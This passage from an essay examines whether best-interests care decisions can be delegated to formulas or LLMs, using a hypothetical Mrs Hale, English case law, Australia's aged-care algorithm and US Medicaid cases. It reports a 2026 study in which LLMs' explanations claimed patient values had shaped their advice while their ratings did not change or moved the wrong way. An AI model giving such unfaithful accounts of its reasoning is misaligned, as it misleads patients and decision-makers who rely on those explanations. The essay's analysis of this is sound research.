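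A trial fortnight at home would also replace some predictions with observation. With Mrs Hale's agreement, or after a proper decision on her behalf, sensors could record whether she opens the fridge or gets up at night, and the neighbour could report how she seems. This could show a good deal about whether she eats, sleeps and is happy to be there. But two weeks without a fall would show almost nothing about how likely she is to fall, because if her yearly risk of serious harm is 28 per cent and spread evenly over the year, the risk in any one fortnight is little more than 1 per cent.

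### Accurate about the wrong thing

The children's models predicted child protection plans and entry into care as proxy measures, or recorded stand-ins, for danger to the child. Both are decisions made by professionals and courts, so even a perfect score would have meant only that the model could predict what services do. These decisions often coincide with danger, but a child whom nobody noticed would count as safe, and a child in care because of an overcautious decision would count as having been at risk.

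The same problem arises with older people, because care records show the services people have used, not everything they need. If Mrs Hale is 84 and her daughter has driven over every evening for two years to cook and put her to bed, the council's file may show no care package. A model that measures need by past services would rate Mrs Hale's need as low, and that rating would be most wrong when her daughter stops coming. When a funding formula relies on such records, people can lose hours of care through the same mistake.

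Measures of ability also fail to account for how people adapt. Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, which often surprises people who have never been disabled. A scale that counted what RFA could do after her brain injury would have placed her near the bottom, but the judge gave weight to her calm and to the way her eyes followed her family. Adaptation can also hide a loss. A care-home resident who has given up asking to go outside may honestly say that she is content, and a contentment score can't show whether she has come to like staying indoors or has stopped expecting anything else.

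Safety is also much easier to count than contentment. Care records include falls, weight loss and missed tablets, but not an afternoon spent talking to the cat. A tool designed to find the arrangement with the fewest recorded incidents might therefore favour a home where residents rarely leave their chairs. Adding a measure of happiness would help, but it would be another proxy. For example, software that detects a wrinkled nose could also count smiles, but Mrs Hale might smile at every care worker out of politeness.

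### People make the same mistakes

None of this shows that human assessors do better. A social worker who fears being blamed for a fall also has a reason to focus on safety and overlook contentment. Relatives' own worries affect how they rate someone else's life, and health professionals can underestimate pain. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* argues for automatic face analysis partly because it may reduce this last bias. Lundberg and colleagues say their point about unpredictability applies to human experts as well as algorithms. The children's models failed to meet a fixed threshold, which doesn't show that social workers would have predicted any better.

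Researchers can also test a tool on thousands of cases and publish how often it is wrong, whereas few social workers ever find out what would have happened under the plan they rejected. But a flaw in a widely used tool affects everyone it is used on in the same way, while the next nurse may notice what one nurse misses. People can also recognise more easily that they are measuring the wrong thing. A social worker who arrives to check for loose rugs may see signs that Mrs Hale is lonely and decide to ask about that, even though it isn't on the form.

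## Can the weighing and the final choice be automated?

By now the social worker may have Mrs Hale's remark about care homes, the views of the daughter and the neighbour, and an estimate of the risk in each place. She still has to decide how much each counts. Section 4 lists what she must consider but gives no weights. English judges have a method for this step that seems at first as if a computer could do it.

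### The balance sheet

The method comes from *Re A (Male Sterilisation)*, in which a mother asked the court to declare that a vasectomy would be in the best interests of her adult son, who had Down's syndrome. The trial judge refused, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. In the appeal, Lord Justice Thorpe recommended that judges draw up a "balance sheet". *An Aide Memoire for a Balancing Act* (Kong, Coggon and colleagues, 2020) sets out his instructions. The judge first lists the proposal's certain benefits, such as foolproof contraception, and then its certain drawbacks, such as the discomfort of the operation. She then adds the possible gains and losses and estimates how likely each one is. The proposal is likely to be in the person's best interests only if the gains exceed the losses by enough to put the account "in relatively significant credit".

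Thorpe meant the balance sheet as a stopgap until Parliament enacted a checklist. Section 4 is arguably that checklist, but the balance sheet remained in use. Kong and colleagues report 64 cases between October 2007 and March 2019 that expressly mention one, and practice guides for social workers and clinicians recommend it.

Several judges have warned against treating the balance sheet as a sum. Lord Justice McFarlane called it an aide-memoire and said that a table can make every entry look equal, like "a map without contours". Mr Justice Holman pointed out that objects on a pair of scales have precise weights, whereas in the case before him he could say only that one factor mattered more or less than another. The Court of Appeal's *Re A (A Child)* (2016) repeated the warning. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re A (A Child)*, almost all the evidence in that case concerned whether the child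 was in pain, which was relevant but not central to the decision. A balance sheet with a long, careful entry on pain could have looked thorough without addressing the central question.

In another case, Mr Justice Cohen had to decide whether doctors should remove a breathing tube from TG, a woman in a vegetative state. He listed two benefits of removing it and five of leaving it in, though he admitted that the fifth might repeat an earlier one. He decided to leave the tube in. Kong and colleagues observe that his reasons appear elsewhere in the judgment. TG was a devout Catholic who believed that only God should end a life, and she would have wanted to remain part of her family in whatever way she could. A program that added up the listed benefits would have reached the same result, but partly by counting what may be the same benefit twice.

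Some judges leave the person's wishes out of the balance sheet. In *Re DD (No.4)(Sterilisation)*, Cobb (2015) put the contraceptive options in a balance sheet, discussed DD's wishes and feelings in a separate part of the judgment, and then drew his conclusion in three paragraphs.

### Whose values set the weights?

If the weights came from Mrs Hale's own values, the social worker's task would at least be clear. *Aintree* moved the law only partly in that direction, and an older disagreement remains about what it means for the test to be "objective". Coggon and Kong (2021), in *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, trace this disagreement to the parliamentary debates on the Act. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Falconer, told the House of Lords that the decision could not simply be the decision-maker's personal value judgement. On that reading, the social worker cannot simply impose their own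 values on Mrs Hale. The explanatory notes and many judges have instead used "objective" to mean that the decision-maker is not bound by the person's values either. In *Re P*, Mr Justice Lewison could not see how someone with the power to decide for another could properly make an unwise decision just because that person would have made it.

Earlier cases don't supply the weights. In *RB v Brighton and Hove City Council*, the Court of Appeal said that judges could "look sideways" at how others had reasoned, but that this had nothing to do with precedent. Readers can also disagree about which factors decided a case. A judge approved a vasectomy for DE, a man with learning difficulties who did not want more children. The Law Gazette's *Adult patient* reports that his wish was a "magnetic factor", but that resuming his long-term relationship and regaining his lost skills and independence were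 at least as important. The comment in 39 Essex Chambers' *Re DE* treats his clear and consistent wish as central. Anyone extracting a numerical weight from the judgment would have to choose between these readings.

### A weighted sum

The simplest formal model gives each option a score between 0 and 1 on each factor, multiplies each score by the factor's weight, and adds the results. Suppose there are only two factors, wishes and safety, and somebody has scored Mrs Hale's options as follows.

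| | Wishes | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Care home | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If wishes have weight *w*, safety has weight 1 − *w*. Home scores 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*), or 0.4 + 0.5*w*. The care home scores 0.2*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), or 0.8 − 0.6*w*. The totals are equal when 1.1*w* = 0.4, so home scores higher when *w* is above about 0.36.

The daughter could do this calculation by hand. If she gives wishes a weight of 0.3, the care home has the higher total, 0.62 to 0.55. If the neighbour gives them a weight of 0.5, staying at home has the higher total, 0.65 to 0.50. They use the same scores but disagree about the weight and who may set it, and further calculation won't show which of them is right.

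The result also depends on the scores. If the neighbour agreed to look in every night, home might score 0.6 for safety and would win whenever wishes had a weight above 0.22. If Mrs Hale enjoyed a trial week in the care home and its score for wishes rose to 0.5, wishes would need at least half the weight for her to go home.

A weight also means nothing until someone fixes the scale for the scores. In the invented risk figures used earlier, Mrs Hale had a 28 per cent chance of serious harm at home and a 20 per cent chance in the care home. If the safety score is simply her chance of avoiding serious harm, home scores 0.72 and the care home 0.80. Home then comes out ahead whenever wishes carry more than about 0.10 of the weight. If the scale is stretched so that the same risks score 0.4 and 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.36. Someone who tells the social worker that safety is "about two-thirds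 of it" has probably not thought about where the scale begins and ends, although this can change which option comes out ahead.

Adding the scores can also rule out a compromise, which few users would notice. Suppose a sheltered flat with a warden scores 0.5 on wishes and 0.55 on safety. Many families would choose it because it is safer than home and closer to what Mrs Hale wanted than the care home. But no value of *w* makes it the winner, because either home or the care home always has a higher total. A programmer could make the flat win by adding a rule that excludes any option scoring below 0.45 on either factor, but that rule would be another judgement about what Mrs Hale should have to put up with.

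Kong and colleagues' deeper objection is that putting safety and a sense of belonging on a single scale treats them as amounts of the same thing, so that enough of one makes up for losing the other. They quote Mr Justice Hedley's remark that he was comparing apples and pears. They think the decision-maker should give each good the consideration it deserves and explain in words why one prevails.

The objection proves less than it seems to. Someone who sends Mrs Hale home has accepted some danger for the sake of belonging, and an observer could find weights that fit that choice, but only by working backwards from a decision that somebody had made without the numbers. The legal theorist Robert Alexy has proposed a coarser scheme, in which judges grade competing principles as light, moderate or serious. This avoids false precision but can produce ties, most likely in hard cases. For example,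 the result is a tie if a move would seriously frustrate Mrs Hale's wishes and staying would seriously endanger her.

### The case for letting software decide

People do this weighing badly, or at least unevenly. The legal scholar Ian Kennedy, writing before the Act, called the best-interests test a form of "ad hocery", in which courts respond intuitively to each case and then present the result as principle. Sir Mark Hedley, looking back on his time as a judge, accepts that a judge's values affect the outcome, including some the judge has never noticed, and that the judgment is unlikely to mention them.

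Kong and colleagues describe a Court of Appeal case about whether a smoking ban in secure psychiatric hospitals breached patients' right to respect for private life. The majority thought smoking was not close enough to a person's identity to qualify. Lord Justice Keene, a non-smoker, thought that for many people it was. If senior judges can reach careful but opposing views after hearing full legal argument, Mrs Hale's future may well depend on which social worker was on duty.

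A formula with published weights would always give the same answer for the same inputs. Families could look up the weight given to safety and campaign to change it. They can't do that with the weight a social worker gives to safety, which she may not know herself and may apply differently when she is tired.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules usually predict at least as well as trained clinicians, and later reviews have mostly supported him. One explanation is that rules apply their weights more consistently than people do. A formula fitted to a social worker's own past decisions might even apply her principles more consistently than she does.

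But that record is about prediction. Researchers could see which patients relapsed and count the correct predictions. No later outcome can show that Mrs Hale's wishes deserved a weight of 0.5. She may have been right to go home even if she falls there, and being content in the care home wouldn't show whether the social worker should have overridden her earlier wish. Meehl's argument supports using statistics to estimate the risks. It also supports consistency, but a formula with a bad weight would apply that weight to everybody.

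Equal treatment has a similar limit. Two women with the same housing, illness and risk of falling should perhaps get different answers if one dreads care homes and the other dreads being alone. A national weight for wishes would treat them alike despite this difference.

A supporter of delegation could reply that the weights should come from each person. Mrs Hale might have revealed hers years ago by choosing between hypothetical combinations of risk, independence and cats, and software could now apply them without the daughter's fear or the social worker's caution. It would be hard to call that disrespectful to her, but it would be substituted judgement, and English law allows her welfare to outweigh what she would have chosen. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the related worry that relatives and doctors might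 feel obliged to follow an accurate preference predictor, even when they believed something else was now better for the patient.

### Weights that depend on the case

Opponents of delegation often argue that nobody can fix the weights in advance. A case described by 39 Essex Chambers seems to show this. EF, a 44-year-old man with Down's syndrome and kidney failure, needed dialysis three times a week and had missed so many sessions that he was at risk of sudden death. He lived with his father, who did not believe EF had a kidney problem. EF strongly wished to stay there and to avoid dialysis. Mr Justice McKendrick authorised his removal to supported living nearby, but thought a court would have been unlikely to separate father and son without the kidney failure.

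So the same wish would probably have prevailed in one situation and did not in the other. But a formula with fixed weights could produce both results, because the kidney failure changes the scores for health and safety. The father's influence over EF's views is a better example of the difficulty, since it bears on how far the wish was EF's own. A designer who anticipated this could add a factor for it, but the next case might depend on something no designer had foreseen, since section 4 has no closed list of relevant circumstances.

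This is a good argument against fixed formulas but a weak one against an LLM, which can respond to any fact that someone describes to it and give that fact more weight in one case than in another. But nobody could then publish the weight given to each fact or check that it stayed the same from one day to the next. It is hard for a developer to offer both fixed, visible weights and a system that adapts to unforeseen facts, and much of the case for delegation assumed that the weights would be fixed and visible.

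Training a model on past judgments would not solve this problem. Judges make only a small proportion of best-interests decisions, and most Court of Protection decisions have no published judgment, so the model would learn from an unusual sample. It would also apply the typical weights in that sample as if they were precedent, although the Court of Appeal has said they are not.

### How far a stated preference moves an LLM

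An LLM that adapts to the case should at least change its advice when a patient says what matters to her. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with two descriptions drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave four LLMs each description, either alone or with one of 12 statements of the patient's preferences, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each LLM recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had decided beforehand which way the rating should move.

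| Model | Rating with no preference stated | Average shift, in points | Moved in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

The models' starting points differed by as much as 1.5 points, more than any of them moved on average when the patient expressed a preference. A hospital's choice of supplier could therefore affect the advice more than the patient's values did. In the chest case alone, GPT-5.2 started at 4 and Claude at 2.

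Basu considers the shifts modest and puts them at 3 to 7 per cent of the maximum. The correct range is 13 to 27 per cent, since the shifts were 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, as the paper's own index shows. Even the corrected figures understate the models' responsiveness. The averages include four statements, such as a request to hear all the options, that Basu did not expect to change the rating in either direction, and a model that starts at 2 can only come down by one point. Nobody knows how far the ratings should have moved, also because someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever she thinks about risk.

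The errors in direction are harder to excuse. Every usable response to a stated preference acknowledged the patient's values, and nearly all indicated that those values had influenced the recommendation. Yet for three of the four models, the rating did not change or moved the wrong way for two or three of the eight statements. So if an LLM's report mentioned Mrs Hale's wish to avoid care homes, that would be poor evidence that the wish had made any difference.

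Basu also tried six ways of improving GPT-5.2's performance on the chest case. In one, the model had to score each treatment on several criteria and weight the criteria by the patient's values, much like the sum for Mrs Hale. The rating then moved as expected for five of the eight statements instead of four, a change too small to be statistically significant. When the model had to list the patient's values before making a recommendation, the rating shifted slightly less on average.

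This was a pilot with two cases and one run of each combination, and the models rated their own advice. All four models came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results are a reason not to hand the weighing to these systems, but they cannot rule out that another system could do it.

### A belief that somebody holds

Wade takes a firmer line, arguing that algorithms cannot recommend a best-interests decision, though they could help with prognosis. He was responding to *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* (2023), an article about software that would predict what incapacitated patients want from their care. He distinguishes asking relatives what the patient would decide from asking them how she would go about deciding. He calls the second approach substituted interests and thinks the Mental Capacity Act uses it. The clinician then has to ask whether the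 patient would accept the treatment plan, given its probable long-term effect on her life.

On this view, software could estimate the probable outcome, and the patient's wishes and values would determine whether it was acceptable. This division is sensible because researchers can check a prognosis against what happens. But it doesn't rule out a larger role for software. Whether Mrs Hale would accept a 28 per cent risk to stay at home is also a question of fact, which a preference predictor is designed to answer. Wade's conclusion is more secure if, as in *Aintree*, somebody must also decide whether her preference should be followed.

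The Act requires somebody to hold a reasonable belief about what is best for her. Similarly, according to guidance from 39 Essex Chambers (2021), a doctor proposing an operation may ask a psychiatrist for an expert opinion on whether the patient has capacity, but cannot delegate the decision. If a doctor can't hand that decision to a better-qualified colleague, a machine's greater accuracy is presumably not enough to justify handing it to the machine.

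A social worker might answer that she believes the care home is best because the system recommended it and the system is reliable. People often form reasonable beliefs this way, from thermometers and weather forecasts. This works for Mrs Hale's risk of falling, where the tool can have a record of successes and failures, but much less well for the weighing, because there is no record of correct weights to judge the tool against. In any case, Parliament could amend the Act to accept a machine's output in place of a belief. The legal argument would apply even to a perfect system while the Act stands, but it doesn't show whether Parliament should keep the Act as it is.

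### Reasons, and what a perfect system would be

Mrs Hale and her daughter can reasonably expect an explanation from someone who is answerable for the decision. An LLM could write a longer and clearer explanation than most social workers have time for, but Basu's results suggest that, with current systems, it might be false. A future system might accurately describe how it reached its answer. The reasons people give are also incomplete, if Hedley is right about judges.

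Answerability is harder to supply by improving the software. The council could accept legal responsibility for the system, and a manager could sign each decision. But if the daughter asked why her mother had to move, the manager might have no better answer than that the system is usually right. That would be a reason to trust the system, but it wouldn't explain why her mother had to move.

It is unclear what a perfect system would be. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, a senior judge, said that the best-interests test ought logically to give only one answer. If so, a perfect system would find it every time. Insisting on a human decision would then sometimes mean sending Mrs Hale to the wrong place for the sake of a principle, which few people would want for their own mother.

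Hedley, by contrast, found that difficult cases had "more than one reasonable answer but only one decision", and he did not know afterwards whether he had been right. If Mrs Hale's case is like this, a perfect system could rule out the unreasonable options, but there would be no single right answer among the rest. Someone entitled to make the choice would still have to decide between home and the care home, and greater accuracy would not give software that entitlement. Parliament has given it to people, who can listen to the family and have to defend their choice if the family goes to court.

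This argument holds however much the technology improves, but it applies only when more than one reasonable option remains, because otherwise there is nothing to weigh. 39 Essex Chambers also report such a case. SL, a 30-year-old woman with autism and epilepsy, lived with her parents. By the end of August 2025 the council had approached 21 supported-living providers, and every one had declined or had no suitable vacancy. When the case came to court, staying at home was the only viable option.

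### Drafting and challenging a person's reasoning

A social worker could use an LLM to help with her reasoning and still make the choice herself. The March 2026 Mental Capacity Report from 39 Essex Chambers calls it "profoundly problematic" to go beyond transcribing interviews with AI and rely on it to complete assessments of capacity or best interests, even with a human in the loop. The report also warns of significant legal risks in using AI for material that goes before the Court of Protection, such as the form on which a professional gives evidence about someone's capacity, until judges have ruled on whether this is acceptable. The risks are greater if nobody discloses that AI was used.

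The rest of the civil courts are in a similar position. New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm's edge* (2026) reports that regulation lags behind practice and that a Civil Justice Council working group is considering further guidance. Proposals for these courts include AI-assisted decisions in low-value claims, where a mistake would lose someone money but not their home.

The editors' warning is most convincing when an LLM writes the reasons. Given the case notes and the words "care home", it can write an account that covers Mrs Hale's wishes, both consultations and the less restrictive options, whether or not the social worker considered them. The daughter, or a judge, would naturally read that account as a record of the social worker's thinking. Even if the social worker edited it, it might still not be one, because she would be starting from a finished argument and looking for mistakes.

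She could instead write her own decision first and then ask the LLM to criticize it. The LLM could look for facts in the notes that she had left out, a worry she had entered twice under different names, or sentences that would fit any woman of 84 with dementia. She would be free to ignore its criticisms, and her own reasons would already be on paper. The editors' wording may allow this check, since the tool would not be completing the assessment.

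Whether it would improve her decisions needs to be tested. One of Basu's six methods used a second prompt to make the model audit its own recommendation against the patient's values. The audit made no difference to the results, but only because nobody fed it back into the recommendation. A worried social worker might treat every objection about falls as a reason to choose the care home. She could reduce that risk by asking for the case against both options.

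The weighted sum may be useful in the same way, as long as nobody lets it choose. Suppose the social worker asks the daughter and the neighbour to fill in the numbers, and both give Mrs Hale's wishes a weight of 0.4. The daughter scores home at 0.2 for safety, so the care home gets the higher total. The neighbour, who expects to look in every night, scores it at 0.6, so home gets the higher total. They disagree about how safe Mrs Hale would be at home, and the social worker can find out whether the neighbour is really able to come. If they had agreed on the scores and disagreed on the weight, more facts about the neighbour would not have helped, and the social worker would have had to decide.

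## What happens when a formula decides how much care someone gets?

The weighted sum for Mrs Hale was an exercise, but governments already use formulas to decide how much care they will pay for. That amount can determine whether living at home is realistic.

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has allocated home-care funding to older people using a formula that assessors cannot overrule. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire whose answers feed two rule-based algorithms. One assigns each person a funding level under Support at Home, the national home-care programme, and the other determines how soon they get the money.

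### From an interview to a funding level

Suppose Mrs Hale lived in Melbourne and wanted help to stay at home. An assessor would interview her in person or, as in about 24 per cent of cases, by phone. He would ask how she manages everyday tasks and choose from fixed answers. If her answers pointed to a particular problem, he would add one or more of 11 established clinical scales, which cover areas such as memory, mobility, incontinence and depression. Officials told a Senate committee in April 2026 that this can take three hours for someone with complex needs. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports the hearing.

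The assessor can also type notes, such as that the daughter is exhausted or that the neighbour is waiting for a hip operation. These notes help him draw up a support plan later, but the algorithm doesn't use them, so a fact recorded only in the notes has no effect on Mrs Hale's funding.

He then runs the algorithm, which puts her in one of eight levels, ranging from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The second algorithm gives her a priority category, which affects how long she waits. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, and was given a wait of ten to eleven months.

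An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision, but the law requires the delegate to set the level by the prescribed method. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, of the health department, replied that delegates check whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm."

Assessors may override the algorithm in a few situations, according to guidance they received just before the launch (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026, released under freedom of information law). They may recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or residential care for someone who won't also receive ongoing home support. They may not move anyone from level 3 to level 4. If Mrs Hale's assessor thought that level 3 was too little to keep her safe at home, he could therefore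 recommend a care home but not a few more hours of help. An English social worker making a best-interests decision would have to consider those extra hours first, as the less restrictive option.

### How the rules were made

The department began work on prototypes in 2020. The following year, a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing Australia's two assessment programmes with one. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played older people. A three-month national pilot from April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments.

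The pilot recorded people's difficulties but did not show how much care would address them. The Hindustan Times article explains that the best way to build such a formula is to find out what services people with different needs require, then check whether those services lead to good results. It reports finding no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts scored how much support someone with a given set of answers would need, and the formula followed their scores.

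Building a formula from expert judgement is a reasonable way to start a new programme, because good outcome data takes years to collect. But it is odd to then let the formula overrule the assessor. Unlike the experts who supplied the scores, he has met Mrs Hale, and he may have much the same training as they do.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the pilot's data. The consultants mainly asked whether the data could support a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. They did not review the modelling, and their scope excluded whether the system would work well enough to replace the human. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before it affected funding. They also found that some of the data was sparse. The scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression were each completed by fewer than 3 per cent of participants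 (about 660 people). Most of the others probably didn't meet the criteria for those scales. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to.

The department says that over 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm. But the committee heard that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, before those assessments took place. The assessments may have improved the algorithm, but they cannot have been the reason for deciding to remove the override.

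### The case for removing the override

Assessors could override the result during the 2022 trial. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the committee that the government had taken that power away. He gave a serious argument for doing so: under the old system, people with similar needs got very different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at the top level, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions.

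Older people in one part of Australia are unlikely to be so much frailer than everyone else. If money is limited, an assessor who is generous to Mrs Hale may also lengthen someone else's wait. Pugh's other evidence is weaker. He said that people had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds because some had received more than they needed. Some no doubt had, but others may have been saving for an emergency or unable to find a care worker.

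Removing the override means the same answers are always treated the same way, but assessors can still record different answers for the same person. If Mrs Hale says that she cooks for herself, one assessor may record that, while another may look in the fridge and record something different. An assessor on the phone can't look in the fridge. Pugh accepted that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it".

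An assessor who can't change the formula's result also has a reason to distort the answers he enters. If he learns which box would move someone up a care level, he may tick it in a borderline case and feel he has done right by them. Nobody has published evidence of how often this happens. If assessors could override the result with written reasons, a manager could audit the overrides, but a distorted answer looks like any other. Keeping the rules secret makes distortion harder, but it also prevents families from checking the result.

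### When a small error changes the level

The Hindustan Times article warns that errors in the 11 scales compound. If each scale were right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in 57 per cent of assessments (0.95 to the power of 11). The other 43 per cent would contain at least one error.

Most people don't take all 11 scales, and with four, 81 per cent would have no errors. The errors also aren't independent, because the answers come from the same interview. A proud woman who plays down her trouble with walking will probably play down her trouble with washing, and an assessor who rushes one scale is likely to rush the next. When errors cluster like this, more people have none. At the extreme, each person's answers would be either all right or all wrong, so 95 per cent of people would have entirely correct answers. The other 5 per cent would fare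 much worse than if errors were independent, provided their errors all ran in the same direction. Someone with dementia who insists that she is fine, and has no relative in the room to disagree, could easily be one of them.

The formula could give the wrong level of care even if an assessor completed all 11 scales perfectly. Researchers may have validated a depression scale for detecting depression, but that doesn't establish how many hours of care a depressed person needs.

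How much a scoring error matters depends on how close the person's score is to a cutoff. Suppose, as a simplification, that the tool adds up points and assigns level 3 for 40 to 49 points and level 4 for 50 to 59. An assessor who records three points too few for each of two women could move one of them down a level without changing the other's.

| | Correct total | Correct level | Recorded total | Level received |
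| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mrs Hale | 51 | 4 | 48 | 3 |
| Another woman | 57 | 4 | 54 | 4 |

The other woman would lose no funding from the same mistake. If people were spread evenly across the band, an error of three points would move three in ten of them down a level. In Support at Home, a person placed one level too low loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A formula that increased funding slightly with each point would avoid these sudden drops, but any score that was too low would then reduce the person's funding.

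### The first year

Between November 2025 and the April hearing, the department registered about 800 requests for internal review. Reviewers had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests had risen nearly sixfold by July.

A decision can survive review and still be a poor one, because a reviewer who has to apply the same rules can correct a wrong answer but not a bad rule. The 13 per cent figure therefore gives the government only some reassurance, even though most decisions survived. Families often don't know how the answers led to the result, so they can't easily tell whether a review is worth requesting. The assessors' own disagreements would have been more informative, but officials could not tell the committee how often delegates had challenged a result. An override would have provided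 that information, because each use would have recorded a case where a trained person thought the formula had failed.

In June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review would not cover human oversight. That month the department also began to let assessors correct mistakes after completing an assessment. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said that the change created inefficiencies and avoided the deeper questions. HelloCare (2026) was more positive, calling it a real improvement for people in absurd situations, but said it did not address the core problem. Both views seem fair. Editing helps someone whose assessor ticked the wrong box, but not someone whose answers are all accurate and whose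 level is still too low.

The Senate then passed a bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, to restore the assessors' authority, although the governing Labor party opposed it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported on 2 July that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, had promised that the government would create its own mechanism instead.

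### What the Ombudsman found

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigates complaints about federal agencies. On 26 October 2026 he published a 104-page report on the system and concluded that the department had administered it unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest account of his findings.

Anderson's criticisms concern how the department designed, explained and supervised the system. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate, but he did not test whether they were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The formula could be more or less accurate than the assessors it overrules.

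In remarks quoted by Orange City Life, Anderson said that the department had failed to understand important parts of the legal rules behind the system, which it had drawn up itself, and might still not understand them. The department had cited its 22,000 trial assessments and its consultations in support of the tool, but he pointed out that these involved earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he found no meaningful consultation on the current model. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required. Those qualifications matter more than they would in a system with an override, because assessors can now influence the result only through the quality of the answers.

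On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out, the department published information about how the classification algorithm works. Anderson welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Unless they could, he said, the tool was a "technological black box". The phrase usually describes models too complicated for anyone to follow, but Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the IAT as a rules-based algorithm, which means people wrote the rules and could have published them from the start.

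The main one of his ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Others would strengthen audits and better explain to people how to seek a review. The department noted the main recommendation without accepting it and pointed to the government's new review route, which should open in January 2027 for people in exceptional circumstances. The government has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

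In November the Senate committee went further than the government had. Its interim report made 19 recommendations and urged an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Labor's senators reserved their position, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

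The committee's override and the government's review route would both put a human back into the process, but at different points. Under the committee's proposal, the assessor who had spent two hours with Mrs Hale could move her from level 3 to level 4 that afternoon. Under the government's, he would refer her case to the department if her circumstances were exceptional, and someone who had never met her would decide. The government's route would be more consistent, because a small central team can compare referrals from across the country. The team could also learn from them where the formula goes wrong. Anderson doubted that the government's route would be enough. Much depends on what counts as exceptional, since it is not unusual for someone to be three points short of the right level.

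### Mistakes that nobody could see

American states have used care formulas for longer, and court cases there have exposed errors that the people affected could hardly have found themselves. The states run Medicaid under federal rules but have much freedom in how they allocate home care.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person received. In 2016 the state replaced their discretion with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. The algorithm gave her 32, although her condition had not improved. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that a legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, had sued on behalf of people whose hours fell. The lawsuit revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours,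 usually too few. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule because the state had not followed the proper procedure for making it.

The assessor could not have caught that error by talking to Dobbs for longer, because her answers were correct and the fault was in the code. An honest explanation of the official rules would not have exposed it either, because the software wasn't following them. To find such a fault, someone has to take a real person's answers, work out the result independently and compare it with the software's. Anderson's question about whether outsiders can reproduce the Australian results is therefore also about whether they can detect this kind of error.

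Idaho used a formula to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some of the budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose how it had calculated them, saying the method was a trade secret. Several people sued, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) a federal judge held that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. Richard Eppink, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who brought the case, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records before building the formula because of problems with the data. The people whose records were kept may well have differed from those whose records were discarded.

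Even a formula without such faults can treat someone differently than another state's formula would. Upturn, an American research group, reported in 2025 that the rules of five states gave different results for the same person. This does not necessarily mean that any state made a mistake, because states may choose to help different people. But it does undermine the claim, often made for these tools, that they measure need, since Mrs Hale could qualify in one state and not in the next with the same need in both.

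### A starting point in England

All three of these systems used a calculated result to limit what a person could receive. English councils also adopted formulas, from the mid-2000s, but the courts have allowed them a smaller role. A council's formula, known as a resource allocation system, gives points for each need and converts the total into a yearly sum. This sum is an indicative budget, a first estimate that the council has to check against the cost of the care the person needs, whereas a binding formula produces the final figure.

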